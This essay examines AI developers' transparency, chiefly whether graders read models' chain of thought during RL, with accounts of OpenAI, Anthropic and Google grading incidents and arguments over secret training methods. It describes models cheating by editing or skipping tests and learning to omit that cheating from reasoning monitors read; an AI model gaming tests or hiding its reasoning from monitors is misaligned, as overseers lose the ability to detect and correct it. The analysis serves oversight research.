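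Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives an average score of 41 points across all 13 companies, 17 fewer than a year earlier. Stanford University (2025) gives the average as 40. The fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive, because the researchers also added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time.

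IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition. The other 12 companies averaged between 36 and 37. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, and not on industry-wide incentives. IBM's score supports this, since IBM operates under many of the same laws as the others. But IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model, so it probably gives up less by publishing its methods than OpenAI or Google would.

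The comparison between companies has other weaknesses. Google and OpenAI prepared their own reports, while the Index team wrote the ones for Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI from what it could find. A company that takes part can point the researchers to obscure disclosures, so it may score slightly better than an equally open company that doesn't. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, started a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished all the scores. He took no further part in the project, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

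For someone interested in safety, the larger limitation is that every indicator counts for one point. A company gets as much credit for explaining how to block a web crawler as for disclosing its training compute. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't directly assess the cards for Astra or its 2026 competitors.

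## Disclosing whether a model's reasoning was graded in training

Outsiders have repeatedly asked companies whether graders read the chain of thought during RL, and a company can answer this in one sentence. In autumn 2025, most leading companies said nothing about it. By October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each described a case in which graders read the reasoning by mistake.

### How grading can teach a model to hide misconduct

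Suppose a company gives a coding model 1 point whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model tries a hard task 16 times, and every attempt passes. Two attempts solve the problem, and the other 14 cheat by changing the tests. In 12 of those 14, the model writes in its chain of thought that it will change the tests. Under the formula DeepSeek used for R1, the model learns nothing from this task, because all 16 attempts have the same score.

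The company now adds a second grader, which reads the chain of thought and sets the score to 0 if it finds a plan to cheat. The 12 open cheats score 0. The two honest solutions and the two silent cheats still score 1, because the grader finds no plan to cheat in their reasoning. Each of these four attempts has an advantage of about 1.73, so training encourages honest work and silent cheating equally.

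On a harder task, the model might find no honest solution. If it mentions its cheating in the reasoning for 14 attempts and leaves it out in 2, those 2 get an advantage of about 2.65, and training reinforces only them. Leaving a sentence out of the reasoning is often easier than solving the problem. A monitor that reads the chain of thought will report less cheating whether the model becomes more honest or only stops mentioning that it cheats.

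Because this formula divides by the spread of the scores, even a tiny penalty can have a strong effect when the scores are otherwise equal. If all 16 attempts pass and the grader takes 0.01 points off one of them for something in its reasoning, that attempt's advantage is −3.87, the same as if it had lost the whole point. In practice, other differences between attempts usually weaken the effect, and a company may use a different formula.

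### OpenAI's experiment of March 2025

OpenAI showed that this can happen in realistic coding tasks. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, first measured how useful the chain of thought is for monitoring when nobody grades it. They had GPT-4o monitor a much stronger reasoning model during its training. That model had discovered two tricks that worked on nearly every task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and raising an error that made the testing software skip them. The monitor caught 60% of these cheats when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the chain of thought.

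The researchers then trained a weaker model on tasks designed to tempt it to cheat. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. A program counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed all the tests as the model left them but failed at least one of the original tests. With ordinary rewards, the model cheated more and more, and usually wrote that it was doing so. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost all the cheating.

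In a second run, the model earned its reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. It cheated less than the first model and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In an example from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the model reasons at length about when a counter should increase, then replaces the failing check with a line of code that does nothing.

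Baker and colleagues also compared the penalized model with a filtered version of the first model, for which they discarded attempts the monitor flagged and tried again up to 32 times. Early in training, the penalized model solved more tasks honestly and cheated no more than the filtered one. About a quarter of the way through, the penalized model's rate of undetected cheating began to rise quickly, while the filtered model's stayed low. But by the middle of training, the filtered model often failed to produce an acceptable attempt in 32 tries.

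The researchers could see this turning point only because they had built tasks in which a program could detect the cheating. A company training a model on thousands of different tasks usually has no such program. OpenAI therefore recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought and treat even light pressure with "extreme caution".

Hiding was easier in this experiment because the monitor couldn't see the model's actions and the cheating was simple enough to carry out without a written plan. A monitor that also saw the edited test would have had a much better chance of catching the cheating. So the experiment shows that CoT grading can teach concealment, but not how much grading it takes in a larger model or whether a model could hide more complicated misconduct.

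### From a joint paper to a line in a system card

Four months later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They called the ability to read a model's reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), about forty researchers signed the paper, and they asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, report the results, methods and limitations in system cards, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

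These requests mostly concern measurements of the finished model. A company could publish a monitorability score without stating what its graders had read. If the score fell, an outsider would know that monitoring had become less reliable, but not whether the company could fix this by changing its graders.

In August 2025, METR published an assurance from OpenAI, given for METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that there had been "no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning". OpenAI added that METR had no particular reason to expect GPT-5's reasoning to be less monitorable than METR would assume. No other leading company had disclosed as much, but critics quickly found gaps in the wording. "Direct" leaves out effects that spread from other training. "To hide" could describe the purpose of the pressure, in which case the assurance could be true even if OpenAI had penalized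 dangerous thoughts, since companies that do so usually aren't trying to teach concealment. The second statement is hard to use without knowing what METR assumed.

That autumn Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, criticized Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI for saying nothing about whether they had graded their models' reasoning in training. He found Anthropic's silence especially striking because its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was otherwise very thorough and had a section on whether the model's reasoning was faithful. He took the omission as some evidence that Anthropic was training against the chain of thought and didn't want to disclose it, though he thought it quite likely that the company just hadn't got around to addressing the subject.

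Greenblatt allowed that some forms of this training might not encourage hiding, and that others might be worth using even if they did. He wanted companies to publish enough for outsiders to decide for themselves, and thought companies should feel some pressure when they didn't. If the details were too commercially valuable to publish, a company could show them to an independent organization such as METR, which would publish its conclusion. One critic replied that companies could exploit this with carefully worded assurances that readers would take to mean more than they did.

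Anthropic disclosed whether the model's reasoning had been graded in training in its next system card, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and clarified this for Sonnet 4.5 too. But the card for Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model released a month later, again omitted this information. Readers could not tell whether Anthropic had changed its training, decided to stop disclosing this, or forgotten to include it.

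### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic has reported that graders saw the chain of thought during the training of several of its models. The first was Claude Opus 4. In the pilot report on sabotage risk that METR reviewed, Anthropic explained that this apparently happened because the company had not been clear about whether it wanted to prevent it.

Anthropic disclosed the second case, a technical error in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, in that model's system card. The error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 RL episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task), mostly near the end of training, when they may have had more influence on the finished model.

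In the third and much larger case, Anthropic reported in its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that another technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of RL episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic traced it to three groups of tasks: using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

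So when Anthropic found the small error in Opus 4.6, it missed a far larger one in the same model. Researchers at Redwood argued that a simple check would have caught it. If someone had inspected what the grader received in 100 randomly chosen episodes, the chance of seeing at least one of the affected 8% would have been

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%.$$

The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. A better test for rare errors is to change only the chain of thought in an attempt and see whether the score changes, which a computer can do for very many episodes. The Redwood researchers estimated that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours, and setting up a fairly reliable process a couple of weeks. They guessed that many teams had been building training tasks in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking all of them.

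They also credited Anthropic for publishing the errors, and noted that its case for the models' safety did not rely much on readable reasoning, which makes the errors less dangerous in themselves. But outsiders saw Anthropic as having made the same kind of mistake more than once, and had to wonder what other parts of its training had not gone as planned.

### OpenAI's scan of its earlier training

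At the time, the Redwood researchers praised OpenAI as the better example because it appeared to keep its graders away from the chain of thought. They based this partly on how openly its models wrote about misbehaving. OpenAI then built an automated system to detect CoT grading, ran it on past training runs, and found that some of its graders had been given the reasoning too. Even well-informed outsiders had not been able to tell this from the models' behavior.

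The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI said that under 3.8% of samples were affected in the worst case. Before publishing its findings, it sent a draft to Redwood Research, whose *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is the main outside assessment. According to the review, 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts went through such a grader.

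OpenAI tested in three ways whether the grading had done harm:

- It compared graders that could read the chain of thought with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that both couldn't read it but had slightly different instructions.
- It tracked a monitorability score over the affected part of training, using the metric that Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, had proposed. The score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
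- It ran separate experiments in which it deliberately rewarded certain properties of the chain of thought, such as sounding more confident. The amounts of RL it tried were not enough to change these properties, although in all but one experiment the pressure affected more samples than in any of the released models.

OpenAI concluded that the grading probably had not substantially affected monitorability. Redwood mostly agreed, writing that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models.

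### Google's unreleased training run

Google reported the clearest harm, in a model it never released. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a training run that it describes as small and "not part of any production model". Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of cases in which the model did not mention the hack in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the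 end.

If the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. A company that watched only the model's language would have seen a large improvement.

Google also compared this run with a similar one in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the start, which makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the change. Baker and colleagues had to build special tasks to see this effect, whereas Google found it in an existing run.

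Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* describes a framework for working out when a company can optimize a model's chain of thought without seriously threatening its legibility. The effect on legibility can depend on whether the reward conflicts with writing out the reasoning that a task needs. For example, a length penalty pushed a model tracking a series of coin flips into abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with certainty. Rewards that don't create such a conflict may do little damage. A description of what a company rewarded is therefore more useful than a statement that it "optimized the chain of thought."

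### How much harm the grading did

People agree that grading a model's chain of thought can make its reasoning less honest, but they disagree about whether it did so in the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released.

Some of the disagreement about Anthropic is over whether the graders had any grounds to consider the model's reasoning. One commenter argued that on computer and office tasks, a grader only needs to check whether the model completed the task, so the reasoning should not have affected the score. Others answered that graders often follow broader instructions, which may include parts of the company's rules for how its models should behave. A grader with such instructions could well mark down a model for writing that it intended to cheat. Outsiders could settle this if Anthropic published the graders' instructions or the results of a test in which it altered the reasoning.

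For OpenAI, the strongest objection is that its tests could miss a rare but important change. Redwood describes a possible case in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader gave it a lower score each time. The model might then learn to stop mentioning such goals while otherwise reasoning as before. OpenAI's monitorability score would stay the same, and the two kinds of grader would still agree almost all the time, so neither test would reveal the problem.

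The pressure in this scenario affects a tiny fraction of all attempts:

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015,$$

or 15 in a million. (The review gives this product as 150 in a million, which is the correct result for a rate of 1%, a rate Redwood thinks the tests can't rule out either.) But frontier RL runs are enormous. Redwood guesses that this one might have involved ten trillion tokens. In that case, 15 in a million would still be 150 million tokens, and at the higher rate it would be 1.5 billion. Redwood thinks that could be more RL than in almost any published research on how quickly monitorability declines.

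OpenAI has not published the actual size of the run because that is commercially sensitive. Redwood calls it the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account. A percentage shows how common the mistake was, but the effect on the model probably depends more on how many times the mistake occurred. Companies normally decline to disclose in system cards how much RL a model received, which also makes it harder to judge a safety incident.

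Redwood put the chance that the grading had suppressed statements about power-seeking or similar concerns at perhaps 3%. If it had, Redwood thought a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action. The bigger concern would be that OpenAI might have missed signs that the model had bad goals, and could have passed the problem on to later models by training them on its outputs.

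OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered its scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood noted that the staff or automated monitors might have read enough attempts to notice a model that mentioned such goals. The evidence looks very reasonable to a reader who assumes that OpenAI's unexplained claims have good explanations, but Redwood wrote that it would be "absolutely not convincing" to someone who suspected the company of selecting favorable results. After Redwood's first draft, OpenAI improved its post by adding answers to Redwood's most important questions.

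Google found a large effect and OpenAI detected none, as one would expect from how each company's grader worked. Google's grader penalized exactly the behavior that the model then stopped mentioning, while OpenAI's could see the reasoning in only a small share of attempts and seems to have mostly ignored it. The grading probably did little damage to the GPT-5.4 models, though the published tests are much better at ruling out a broad decline than the loss of a few rare admissions. Anthropic's graders could see the reasoning in a larger share of episodes, so outsiders need to know more about what the graders did with it.

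Greenblatt suspects that the accidents weren't the main problem. He guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their answers. Training that rewards careful answers could then also make the reasoning more guarded. Redwood similarly warns against focusing too much on accidental CoT grading, since other parts of training could matter more.

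### Whether any framework required the disclosures

None of the three companies had a framework that clearly required it to publish these facts. OpenAI promises to publish context that was decisive in a decision to deploy a model. But it found the grading by scanning old training runs, so presumably nobody had considered the grading when the company released the models.

Anthropic had a stronger duty to disclose, because its Risk Reports must include anything material to its analysis. It could still have argued that an error in reading the chain of thought was not material, since its safety case did not depend much on the chain of thought. Google's clause on informing governments is the least relevant to its disclosure, because the small run was not part of any production model.

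Whether the Seoul commitments and the EU's rules on updating a Model Report call for disclosure depends largely on whether the grading affected a company's safeguards or its case for accepting a risk. A company that concludes, as OpenAI did, that the grading probably had no substantial effect could decide that it has nothing to report. The Model Report must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, according to TNW. Those samples would help an official check the test results, but they wouldn't show what a grader had read during training.

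California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but makes an exception for statements made in good faith. The exception would probably protect a company that had honestly but wrongly claimed that no grader saw the chain of thought. Repeating the claim after a scan had shown it to be false would be much riskier. The law therefore gives companies a reason to correct or drop an old assurance once they know it is false, but not to look for errors.

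All three disclosures were therefore largely voluntary. The companies deserve credit for that, but voluntary disclosure also gives companies a reason not to look for mistakes. OpenAI found its mistakes because it built a tool to look for them, and then drew criticism for what it found. A company that never looks has nothing embarrassing to publish and can truthfully say it isn't aware of any chain-of-thought grading.

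### What an assurance can leave open

An assurance about CoT grading can be accurate and still give readers the wrong impression:

| What a company might say | What could still be true |
|---|---|
| "We applied no direct pressure to hide reasoning" | A grader penalized dangerous thoughts, and the model learned to hide them |
| "Our policy is not to grade the chain of thought" | Some graders read it because of a bug |
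| "Graders do not see the chain of thought during RL" | Before RL, the company trained the model to imitate reasoning from an older model whose reasoning graders had read |
| "Our tests found no loss of monitorability" | The tests did not cover the rare statements that matter most |

Baker and colleagues describe several less obvious kinds of pressure. If a company uses its monitor to find flaws in its training tasks and repairs only those, the cheats the monitor misses keep earning rewards. If users see a summary of the reasoning and choose between two answers, their preferences can shape what the model writes. A penalty for long reasoning might lead the model to do more work without writing it down. Training the model to give acceptable answers can also affect its reasoning, because the same network produces both. Baker and colleagues expected these pressures to be weaker than training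 directly against a monitor, but thought they needed more research.

The boundary of the chain of thought is also becoming harder to define. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that models increasingly mix reasoning with using tools and communicating with people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions. If a model works out a plan in a message to another AI, a grader that reads the message is reading some of the model's reasoning, even if the company never shows the grader anything labeled "chain of thought".

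A useful disclosure would therefore state what graders could read, the share of attempts and kinds of tasks in which they could read it, what they graded for, and how the company checked this. It would also cover the examples of reasoning that the model imitated before RL. This would fit in a short paragraph and would not help a competitor much. The absolute amount of RL is more sensitive, but the company could show it to a reviewer, as Greenblatt suggested.

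### Reasoning that becomes less informative without grading

Even a complete and accurate statement that no grader read the chain of thought would no longer be enough to show that monitoring works. According to its system card, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 60.9% of cases where the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI thought direct grading probably did not cause the increase.

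The release of Astra led to a dispute about another change in training methods. The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a model processes the same text several times internally before writing anything. This lets a model do more of its reasoning without leaving a written record. According to TNW, Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition math problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. He and colleagues at Redwood had recently relied heavily on chains of thought to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and he argued that hidden reasoning would have greatly undermined that work.

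Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He disclosed that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which reassured some of the critics. This was a useful fact about the model's design that gave away very little, and OpenAI published it only after a leak had alarmed people. Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 position paper. In the Astra card, OpenAI promises not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that its models are aligned, but it doesn't specify the limit.

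In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave a broader explanation, based on measurements of how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control the chain of thought when they write one. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while RL and training on text written by other models could increase control over it. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Several kinds of change in training methods can therefore weaken a monitor, but companies have learned to report only chain-of-thought grading.

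The UK AI Security Institute has found the same general trend in its tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected. Visible reasoning is becoming less informative about what a model is doing. Because the institute runs its own tests, its findings don't depend on a company's account of its graders, but it needs enough time with each model. It could not finish testing how well monitors catch Astra when the model acts as an agent. It also warned that Astra might have seen some of the math problems during training.

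## Arguments for keeping training methods secret and for sharing them

Outsiders would have to guess much less if companies published their training methods. But companies have good reasons to keep them secret, including safety as well as profit.

### The case for secrecy

A company may pay for many failed experiments before it finds a training method that works, and a competitor who reads a good description of that method can skip nearly all of them. If companies had to publish their methods immediately, they would have less reason to fund the research.

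The gain to a competitor can be large. Suppose a new method makes training three times as efficient, and a rival can afford $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Once the rival learns the method, its effective compute is

$$3 \times 4 \times 10^{25} = 1.2 \times 10^{26}.$$

It can now match a model that would have taken $10^{26}$ operations under the old method, without buying any more chips.

A rival that uses a published method may be less careful than the company that found it, and nobody can publish only to responsible developers. A careful company can use a lead to slow down when something goes wrong. A two-week pause, like OpenAI's halt to some of its RL in August 2026, would use up a two-week lead but only a small part of a six-month one.

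The concern extends to methods that a company has found but isn't using. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) warns that if companies stop at an agreed limit but keep improving their algorithms, they will build up unused progress. A leak or theft could then speed up other developers. Publishing the methods would spread them even faster.

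Publishing a method could also help people misuse AI. A criminal group could download an open-weight model and use a published RL method to train it further to find software vulnerabilities. An attacker who knows exactly what a grader penalized during safety training also has a better idea of what it missed. Both risks come mainly from publishing the full method. It's hard to see how a criminal would benefit from learning whether a grader read the chain of thought.

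### Why better methods raise the stakes on both sides

Kaplan holds that recent gains in capability have come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that set performance records. Kaplan also compared three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The comparison is rough because the test settings varied, but it suggests that most of the improvement came after pretraining.

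If Kaplan is right, secrecy is worth more than it used to be. When progress comes mostly from hardware, a rival who reads about a new method still lacks the chips, but when it comes mostly from methods, the description may be most of what the rival is missing. The secrets could soon become even more valuable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work.

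But the hidden information also matters more for safety. Outsiders can roughly estimate a company's computing power from its chips and electricity use, but they can't see a better algorithm. Rules based on computing power also miss more models. California's law covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 seem to fall outside it.

Kaplan thinks that relying more on RL could make models more likely to diverge from what their developers intend. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the settings a model practices in, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developers train it.

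It is therefore hard to claim both that training methods explain most of the gains and that outsiders can judge a model's safety without knowing anything about those methods. A company could answer that evaluators need only a few facts, such as what the graders rewarded, while the commercial value is in the recipe. That is mostly right, but some of the facts evaluators need are also commercially sensitive. To judge OpenAI's grading accident, Redwood most wanted to know how much RL went into GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI withheld that information as commercially sensitive.

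### The case for sharing

Researchers can't study the failures of a method they don't know exists, and they struggle to ask about it. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes this problem from her work on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had to work out its argument about risk in advance, then write questions that were obviously connected to misalignment at a glance. It could ask about dangers it already suspected, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, which is the kind of open question most likely to reveal a problem nobody had thought of.

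The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. When METR could talk to more people, those people raised many new considerations.

Outsiders can analyze a company's data quickly once it is published. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve on November 22, 2026. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) showed that the loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times the rate of 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025. Improvement in capability scores did not speed up nearly as much, and Radar Digital reports that researchers don't yet agree on why. Before the release, only people with access to OpenAI's data could have worked on that question.

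Another argument for sharing is that companies decide for themselves what to leave out. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in Anthropic's system cards and Risk Reports, which run to hundreds of pages. A reviewer such as METR can tell the public that a redaction exists, but the public still can't assess what was redacted.

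Secrecy also slows the spread of safety techniques. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Those documents are rarely detailed enough for another company to copy the techniques they describe. She also argues that outside scientists can't tell a good evaluator from a lenient one unless evaluators publish their evidence.

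The most ambitious proposal for sharing is AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a policy scenario in which the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence and make all AI research public. Everyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see, such as training code, but model weights and customer data stay protected. Because the deal binds every developer, no company falls behind by being the only one to publish. Cotra likes the idea but acknowledges that it would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

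Kaplan's figures led to a new objection to Plan A, which relies on governments monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit the published algorithms. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, argues that if frontier models need less than $10^{26}$ operations, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to train them, or may be soon. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figure covers most Claude models but probably not the strongest. He guesses that one of those, Fable 5.0, took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and that newer methods would cut this to about $10^{26}$. If so, his guess supports the objection as much as it answers it, because the most dangerous models still need a fairly large amount of computation, but better methods can cut that amount by two-thirds.

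### The 130 days between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1

Much of this dispute depends on how long a secret lasts. If rivals soon rediscover a method, keeping it secret gives a company little protection but still delays outsiders who want to study it. The best-known test began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and kept both the training method and the raw chains of thought private. It ended 130 days later, on January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a detailed account of its training.

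DeepSeek released R1 130 days after o1-preview, so OpenAI's secrecy can't have delayed it by more than that, and the delay was probably much shorter. DeepSeek showed a preview of its reasoning model on November 20, only 69 days after o1-preview. R1 also needed a strong pretrained model, and DeepSeek did not release DeepSeek-V3 until December 26. Even if DeepSeek had known OpenAI's full training method in September, it would have needed time to build R1.

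Secrecy may have held back weaker developers for longer. Those without much RL research of their own could not easily follow OpenAI until DeepSeek explained how. This only partly supports the argument about less careful developers, because one competitor ended the secrecy for everyone.

During those months, outside safety researchers could question o1-preview and read summaries of its reasoning. They couldn't read the reasoning itself, find out what OpenAI had rewarded, or repeat the training with a different grader. In late November, Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview, a smaller reasoning model whose chains of thought anyone could read, but the company published little about its training. With R1, researchers could also connect the reasoning they read to particular rewards.

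OpenAI warned at o1's launch against training the chain of thought to please users, but it didn't publish its experiment on how such training can teach concealment until March 2025. The delay mattered because the main question was already known, and an outside team with a suitable model and a description of the method could have tried something similar in autumn 2024.

Outsiders also couldn't learn from R1 what OpenAI had done. They had to wait until November 2026, 26 months after the release of o1-preview, for figures showing that o1 and GPT-4o had nearly the same pretraining loss.

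The episode is weak evidence about complete secrecy, because OpenAI disclosed the main idea on the first day. Competitors learned that large-scale RL on the chain of thought worked and that more of it worked better, so they knew which experiments to try. DeepSeek was also unusually well prepared, having published the GRPO algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. A method that a company never announced, or one that required rarer expertise, might stay secret for much longer.

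The 130 days show that a few months of secrecy can be valuable to a company without preventing a method from spreading. A few months may matter more now, since OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in about four months in 2026. The episode does not show that the late start of outside research caused any harm, or that R1's release made AI safer overall. The release gave outsiders a model to study, but it also showed everyone else how to build more of them.

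### Options between secrecy and full publication

A company can disclose part of a method, disclose it to fewer people, or disclose it later.

| Option | What it reveals | Who learns it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | That the method has changed | Everyone | Rerun old tests and question their settings |
| Fixed safety questions | Selected facts, such as what graders could read | Everyone, if the company publishes the answers | Choose suitable monitors and compare companies |
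| Confidential briefing | Potentially the whole method | A few evaluators | Check the company's claims and publish a judgment |
| Filing with a regulator | A description of the method | Officials | Ask questions and, with legal authority, demand changes |
| Delayed publication | Potentially the whole method | Everyone, but late | Repeat the training and study its failures |

**Public notice.** In AGORA's copy of the commitments, the signatories at Seoul agree to explain publicly when their approaches to safety change. Public notice would extend that promise to changes in training. One objection is that companies adjust their training constantly, so readers would soon ignore the notices. A company could avoid this by announcing only new stages, algorithms, reward sources and architectures. Another objection is that a notice would show rivals what to investigate, as OpenAI's announcement of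 o1 did. This is a real disadvantage for a company whose rivals don't know why its model improved.

A notice can also prevent confusion like the dispute over Astra's recurrent depth. Pachocki later reassured people by stating a limit on the depth of the model's computation, which he could have published in the system card. Still, a notice alone wouldn't have shown whether Astra's reasoning was safe to rely on.

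Companies could answer a fixed set of safety questions, as four did in METR's pilot. All four said they did not use architectures that let a model think in "neuralese" (internal signals that people can't read) instead of English. That answer takes one sentence and is useful to anyone who relies on a chain-of-thought monitor. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also uses a fixed survey, with 16 questions on whistleblowing, six on external testing before release and three on internal deployments. Ryan Greenblatt has asked companies to disclose whether and how they train against the chain of thought, and such a survey could easily include that question.

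Cotra's experience suggests that the main limitation of fixed questions is that they cover only known dangers. Answers also go out of date. The companies answered METR in early 2026, and by September people were arguing about the architecture of Astra. Companies could answer again for every major model, using published definitions. They could also answer one open question about what else in the training a safety tester would want to know. A company could answer narrowly, but would find it harder to claim later that nobody had asked.

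Greenblatt suggested confidential briefings for facts about chain-of-thought training that are too valuable to publish. Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic is giving such evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Kaplan's proposal for pacing AI development also includes independent evaluators with access to companies' internal processes.

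Evaluators sometimes need to know the training method to check a simple number. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to stay within a limit on how low its model's pretraining loss may go. The company could train the model never to write the letter Z. The model would then assign zero probability to every Z in the test text, and its loss, which averages the negative logarithms of probabilities, would be infinite. That is the worst possible score, but the model could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice this trick, but an auditor might have to read the training algorithm and the data to catch a subtler one.

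The public, however, has to trust the evaluators, who may depend on the company for future access. A vague assurance could also mislead people more than silence would. Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can. For its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR published a methodology appendix but not the prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the findings about as well as she can. METR's later assessment of Anthropic fell well short of that standard, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

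The EU already requires companies to file information about their training methods with a regulator, and at Seoul companies agreed to share fuller information with their home governments "as appropriate". A legal duty covers competitors equally, so a company doesn't fall behind by being candid. But a government office that holds every company's methods is an attractive target for spies, and officials who find a problem may not be free to warn researchers. Filing only the facts that matter for safety would reduce the risk from spying, but the law would still need to let officials publish warnings that leave out trade secrets.

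OpenAI and Anthropic have come closest to delayed publication with their loss curves, which include figures for models that are years old. If OpenAI had published o1-preview's training recipe six months after releasing the model, it would have done so on March 12, 2025, 51 days after DeepSeek released R1. By then DeepSeek had revealed a method that worked about as well, so OpenAI would have had less to lose by publishing.

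OpenAI would still have lost something by publishing o1's recipe after a delay, because companies keep using a method after they replace the model. OpenAI seems to have trained o3 mainly by doing much more of the same kind of RL, so o1's recipe could have helped a rival copy a newer and stronger model. Waiting until the method is obsolete would solve that problem but make the information much less useful for safety. Even six months may be too long at the current pace. With that delay, the recipe for GPT-6 Astra would appear in March 2027, after OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Delay therefore suits the recipe better than the safety facts, which a company could publish on the day of release.
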